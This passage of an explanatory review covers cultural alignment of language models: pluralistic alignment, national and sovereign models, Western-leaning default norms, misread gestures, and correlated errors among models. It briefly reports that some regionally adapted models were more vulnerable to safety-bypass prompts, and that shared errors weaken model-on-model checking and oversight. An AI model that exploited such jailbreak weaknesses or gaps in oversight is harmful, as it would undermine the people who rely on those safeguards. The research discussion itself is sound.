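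But even a perfectly balanced group of raters can only choose between the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would like the chatbot to mention their faith, and others would prefer a secular reply. If every answer is secular, the raters who want a religious one can't express that preference.

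The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to see how often this happens. Participants read everyday requests and picked the best of four answers, some of which the researchers had selected to express particular values. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, almost all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences. Some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

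Taking several answers from the same model added little variety. On average, only 15 per cent of sets of four answers included a traditional one, and 30 per cent included one that expressed survival values. When the researchers asked a model to write "four responses that represent diverse values" at once, these figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent. The models could write traditional answers but rarely did so unless asked for diverse values, much as they could identify a user's country but did not use that information.

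Zhang and colleagues then used each kind of answer to try to move models towards each end of the two axes, with four alignment methods, including prompting. All four methods worked poorly with PRISM's original answers, although those came from 21 models. Every method worked better in every direction with the more varied answers, even though a single model had written them all. As with balanced sets of training faces, including more groups wasn't enough by itself.

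The results depend partly on GPT-4o, which judged the values each answer expressed. It was right on 80 to 91 per cent of the answers that the researchers had already labelled. That isn't accurate enough to confirm small differences, but errors of this size probably can't explain a rise from 15 to 60 per cent.

The researchers used the new method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 sets of answers, so developers can see where raters disagree instead of training on one person's choice. None of the five countries is in East Asia, Africa or the Middle East, so the dataset can't show directly what people there prefer.

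### Models for one country or region

Some researchers train a separate model for each country instead of widening one model's range. Zhang, Chen and colleagues at Peking University did this for eight countries, including China, Iraq, Thailand and the United States, in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025). They had a language model turn World Values Survey answers into about 150,000 written questions and answers, keeping the original proportions. If 70 per cent of Thai respondents had chosen an option, about 70 of every 100 Thai examples for that question expressed it.

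The finished models landed near their countries on the cultural map and on Hofstede's dimensions. The map uses questions from the survey the models trained on, so the match there may come partly from memory. Hofstede's questionnaire is a more independent test. Czolgowski and Iyasele had less success with Qwen, perhaps because they trained it only on each group's most common answers.

When the Peking University team had the American and Thai models debate contentious topics, their agreements shifted towards the values of English-speaking countries. The original model's leaning towards those values may have survived fine-tuning, although the debate format could also have favoured one side. The two models reached more even compromises under a different procedure, which rewarded each model for keeping to its principles as well as for making acceptable proposals.

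Governments and research groups have also supported models for their own languages. Tao and colleagues mention a Swedish version of GPT from the research centre AI Sweden and a Japanese government project to develop a Japanese counterpart to ChatGPT. But Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) argue in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that fluency in a language doesn't guarantee a fit with local values.

Many regional models are also built on foreign ones. Saudi and Chinese developers built AceGPT for Arabic speakers from Meta's Llama 2, and the Polish model Bielik is based on a model from Mistral. In the survey tests described earlier, neither clearly showed local values.

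Training only on local text might not solve the problem either. Nguyen and Ahmad cite research by Naous and colleagues that tested models by swapping names and other items from Arab and Western culture. Even models trained only on Arabic favoured the Western items when prompted in Arabic. This may be because Arabic websites also cover Western subjects such as American films and European football.

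The best evidence that local pretraining can help is still the comparison by Ananthram and colleagues. The model trained on more Chinese text was less biased towards the West when prompted in Chinese, both on paintings and on questions about photographs, so the benefit may extend to both interpretation and knowledge.

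## What the evidence implies for alignment across cultures

A face match is either right or wrong, so developers of face recognition software can aim for fewer errors in every group. Advice often has no correct answer to aim for. Suppose one chatbot encourages a newly married woman to keep her job against her in-laws' wishes, and another encourages her to put the family first. People disagree about which answer is better, and more data about such families won't settle the disagreement.

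Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if nearly everyone would agree with it whatever their background. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. Many moral questions have several reasonable answers, although a few, such as whether slavery is acceptable, come close to having a correct one by this definition.

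### What a blind spot can mean for values

A model can still have blind spots about values, because some parts of a value judgement have right answers. For example, it can fail to notice a relevant consideration. If a user asks whether to move an elderly father into a care home, a model might discuss cost and medical care without mentioning that the move could shame the family in the user's community. The user may decide that shame shouldn't count, but can't weigh it if the advice leaves it out. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers test moral reasoning in AI, points out that test designers usually choose the relevant features of each scenario in advance, so the test will also omit any consideration they haven't thought of.

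A model can also misjudge what other people believe. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours were in 10 situations. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings. All four models underestimated the differences between societies, producing a spread less than half as large as the real one. The models were also poor at telling which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with an average correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33 between their estimates and the survey. They did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about differences in what counts as vulgar.

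The same experiment shows how a model can present one society's view as neutral. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States was second closest. A user who asks whether something is acceptable without naming a place therefore gets roughly the model's idea of American norms, with no warning that it is American. That idea isn't especially accurate, since the real norms of between 3 and 23 other societies, depending on the model, were closer to these default ratings than real American norms were.

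### When a model misreads the situation

Perception alignment means that a model perceives a situation as the people involved do. Without it, a model can share a person's principles and still fail to recognize that they apply. *Designing a Future Worth Wanting* (2022) gives the example of someone studying a map in the street. A passer-by who believes in helping strangers still has to work out from the person's face and posture whether they are lost or just planning a route.

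Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, analysed a closely related problem in systems that infer what people want from what they do. For example, a woman might always walk around a patch of grass because it is a grave. A system with no concept of a grave might conclude that she likes long walks. It would misjudge her values because it misunderstood the situation, and watching her for longer would only make it more confident. Rane and colleagues found that people avoid this mistake by also considering which concepts the other person is using.

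Crossed fingers mean good luck in the United States, but in parts of Vietnam they can be deeply offensive, particularly to women. Suppose a charity asks an image generator for a poster wishing its Vietnamese staff good luck. To choose a suitable picture, the generator needs both a rule against insulting the audience and the knowledge that this gesture would insult them. With only the rule, it may well draw crossed fingers. A stricter rule about politeness won't help, because the generator already treats the gesture as polite.

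In *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on 25 gestures in 85 countries. They asked models how to express a gesture's harmless American meaning in places where the gesture is offensive. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 drew the offensive gesture 84 per cent of the time. Among language models, versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 suggested the offensive gesture in 21 to 41 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-4 and 47 to 69 per cent for versions of Llama 3.1. Qwen's Chinese origin didn't prevent the mistake, though its largest version did better than the largest Llama.

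These models date from 2024 or earlier. The test also counts a gesture as offensive if even one of about five annotators called it hateful, so some of the "errors" are cases where local people disagree. But newer models also misread cultural material. In *MSQA* (2026), a test of factual questions written by native speakers, every model's most common error was misidentifying a practice, belief or symbol. These errors made up 47 per cent of all wrong answers.

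General caution doesn't solve the problem, because a travel assistant that warned people against most harmless gestures wouldn't be much use. When Yerukola and colleagues showed GPT-4o gestures and asked whether each was offensive in a given country, it recognised 87 per cent of the offensive ones but only 42 per cent of the harmless ones.

The meaning of a gesture in Hanoi is a matter of fact, so the lessons from face recognition apply, and local examples should help. Developers can also test perception separately by asking a model what a gesture means to the people present before asking whether it is acceptable. If the model gets the meaning right but still gives a verdict the developers dislike, the disagreement is probably about values. But a model may state a fact correctly when asked and still not use it, as happened with units of measurement. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require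 Cultural Reasoning* (2025) cites research that found the same problem in advice for countries with different values.

### Matching each population's values

Better perception does not settle whose values a model should follow. An obvious candidate is the people who use it. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) defends local norms by rejecting what it calls the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that people's values would converge if everyone reasoned well enough. Without that assumption, there may be no single set of values for developers to discover, so fitting a system to the community it serves looks more sensible. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) similarly treats appropriate behaviour as something communities construct.

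Developers can already align a model with a particular culture to some extent. *PLURAL* (2026) reports that training on preferences from one country brought a model closer to that country's average, although post-training could also erase some of what makes each country distinctive.

The main objection is that national averages hide disagreement. If half a country rates the justifiability of divorce 10 out of 10 and the other half rates it 1, the average is 5.5, a rating nobody gave. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) measures how much a person's country matters. It compares ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, and scores how closely each person's survey answers match each model's.

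A person's country predicted this score at least as well as 15 social factors combined, including education, income and religion. But country and social factors together explained only 28 to 43 per cent of the variation, depending on the model, so most of it was among people who were alike on all these factors. The models also matched richer and better-educated people more closely, which a developer who looked only at national averages would miss.

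Supporters of national matching can reply that country is still informative, since the differences between countries hardly changed when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the data to give every country a similar social mix. This reply is weaker for abstract personal values. On 21 questions about them, country explained much less for most of the models.

Another objection is that a faithful match would include a population's prejudices. In a country where most people condemn homosexuality, a gay teenager asking for advice would get the majority's condemnation. *PLURAL* leaves open whether this would be faithful representation or harmful bias. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes a different target, in which the people affected negotiate standards for each job an AI system does. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, for example, whatever its passengers prefer.

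### Representing several views

Pluralistic alignment aims to make models represent the range of people's values instead of one view. Sorensen and colleagues describe three versions of it, which would produce different answers to the question about the care home:

- **Overton pluralism.** The model sets out all the reasonable answers, with the case for each. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable.
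- **Steerable pluralism.** The model answers from a stated point of view, such as a Confucian or a Catholic one, when the user asks for it.
- **Distributional pluralism.** The model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 70 per cent of that population would keep the father at home, so would 70 per cent of the model's answers.

Distributional pluralism suits researchers who want to simulate a survey, but it would be odd in a model that gives advice, because two people with the same problem could get opposite advice by chance. It also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. A company with users everywhere also has to decide which population to copy. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, argues that researchers should always state whether the judgements they are using come from a country, a subgroup or everyone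 together.

Overton pluralism seems better suited to advice, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training even a small model to offer several perspectives. The most serious objection is false balance, since a model might present a fringe opinion as equal to a well-supported one, and somebody has to decide which opinions are reasonable enough to include. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that models could state how much support each answer has, but say current models struggle to do this. The experiment by Eriksson and colleagues gives a more recent reason for doubt, because a model that underestimates how much societies differ is likely to misstate how many people hold each view.

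Steerable pluralism avoids some of these problems because the user chooses the viewpoint. But it can produce stereotypes if the viewpoint is as broad as "Asian", and developers still have to decide which viewpoints to refuse.

### Holding to a common minimum

Some philosophers think developers should look for principles that people can accept for different reasons. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) aims to find fair principles for AI instead of proving which moral theory is true. It borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an "overlapping consensus." A Muslim, a Buddhist and an atheist may all oppose torture without agreeing on why it is wrong. Human rights are the leading candidate for such a consensus, since many moral traditions support them.

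*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) proposes a narrower minimum of basic protections against interference. It argues that countries could agree on these much more easily than on a full set of human values, which vary within countries as well as between them.

Critics object that human rights are a Western idea, and that imposing them through software would repeat the problem they are meant to solve. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) replies that people all over the world, including indigenous movements and Arab Spring protesters, have claimed these rights for themselves. This is a good reply to the charge that rights serve only Westerners, but it doesn't show that people agree on how to apply them. Two governments can endorse free expression and still disagree about whether a particular protest threatens public order.

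A minimum also leaves most everyday questions open. Human rights forbid a family to force a woman out of her career, but they don't settle whether she should give it up. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* accepts that respect for rights is necessary but not sufficient. The position therefore works best combined with pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues allow for restrictions on which answers count as reasonable, and a list of basic rights could supply some of those restrictions. The gay teenager's chatbot could then explain what most people nearby believe without joining in the condemnation.

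### Leaving the choice to states

Governments can also build or sponsor their own models. Saudi Arabia has founded a company, HUMAIN, to develop Arabic models, and India has a national AI programme worth about $1.1 billion, according to *Sovereign AI* (2025). The main cultural reasons for doing so, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), are that a national model could respect local taboos, follow local law and help preserve traditions that younger people are abandoning for global ones.

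One objection is that a government may impose its own views on its citizens, and China's content rules show that this is a practical concern. Supporters could answer that citizens have even less control over a foreign company. That answer is more convincing for democracies, where voters can at least replace the government. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* adds that advanced AI may be too global to divide by territory. According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), such models may not always serve the communities they are said to represent, because companies can use the language of cultural preservation to justify extracting data and labour from those communities.

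There is also the question of whether national models know their own countries better. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, gave ten models questions from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. These are the results for the four large models on three of the six countries:

| Model | Developer's country | French questions (%) | Chinese questions (%) | Korean questions (%) |
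|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-123B | France | 95.2 | 67.9 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2-72B | China | 90.5 | 85.3 | 55.9 |
| HyperClovaX | South Korea | 90.5 | 54.1 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 98.1 | 81.7 | 87.6 |

Without GPT-4o, each model leads on questions about its own country. With GPT-4o included, only Qwen keeps that lead, which may partly reflect familiarity with the test, because the Chinese questions came from C-Eval, a public benchmark on which Alibaba reports Qwen's results. A strong foreign model can evidently answer questions about Korea better than a Korean one, although GPT-4o's overall ability makes the comparison uneven.

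Small models adapted for one region did worse. A Thai model built on Llama 3 answered 45.8 per cent of the Thai questions correctly, slightly less than Llama 3 (47.1 per cent). The Thai model and a Swedish one built the same way were also two to three times as vulnerable as Llama 3 to prompts designed to bypass their safety training. These models are now old, and the questions tested knowledge rather than values. A Korean government could still reasonably want a model that it controls, but it shouldn't assume that such a model will understand Korea better.

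### Whether models from different countries can check one another

A developer could find blind spots by comparing answers from models built in different countries and investigating where they disagree, but only if the models tend to make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested that assumption on two large sets of multiple-choice results. In one, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

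Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often. But more accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this, since two accurate models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve.

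Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what such agreement does to a panel. Nine models from American, Chinese and French companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most people had chosen out of 100. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

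*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 per cent of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9 per cent of cases.

Choosing judges from different countries didn't guarantee independence. The errors of the French Mistral and the Chinese DeepSeek correlated at 0.56, compared with 0.44 for two OpenAI models. The least correlated pair, at 0.16, was Google's Gemini and a version of Meta's Llama, both American. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth about twice as many independent votes. However, all the judging was in English, and none of it was about culture.

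Shared training data could produce this pattern. Suppose common web text causes every model to get the same 10 per cent of questions wrong, and each model independently gets a tenth of the rest wrong. Each model is then wrong on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent, of questions. Two models are both wrong on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1², or 10.9 per cent, compared with 0.19², or 3.6 per cent, if all their errors were independent. Nine models would still all be wrong on just over 10 per cent, because extra models can correct only the independent mistakes. Distillation would have a similar effect by passing one model's errors to another.

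Nobody has shown that training data is the main cause, though. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 15 small models made strongly correlated errors when estimating quantities. The correlations did not clearly differ between models from the same family and models from different families, and the paper doesn't identify a cause.

The same problem appears in questions about particular places. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, less than the best single model (90.5 per cent), although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

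*Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) asked people in nine countries what mattered most in their own culture, and compared the answers with descriptions by three American models. The models' errors correlated with one another at above 0.97. Part of this correlation comes from measuring every model against the same human answers. Buildings and physical spaces made up 45 per cent of mentions in those answers, so any models that gave them less attention would have similar errors.

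Evidence on open-ended answers is weaker still. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of the similarity reported in one prominent study arose because the models were answering the same prompt. Some similarity remained after they accounted for this.

Using models from one country to check those from another is most useful where a model's origin affects its answers. For example, an American model can describe a dissident whom a Chinese model refuses to discuss, and a Chinese model can correct an American one on traditional Chinese culture. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026) found that American models did worse on traditional Chinese culture, especially on the deeds of famous figures.

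But comparing models with each other can't reveal a leaning they share. The Chinese and American models tested on the moral surveys were all closer to American respondents, so if DeepSeek and Claude give the same answer about divorce, that is little evidence that Chinese people would too. Using one model to grade another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge tends to accept wrong answers that match its own. To find a shared leaning, developers need to compare the models with people who live in the place concerned.
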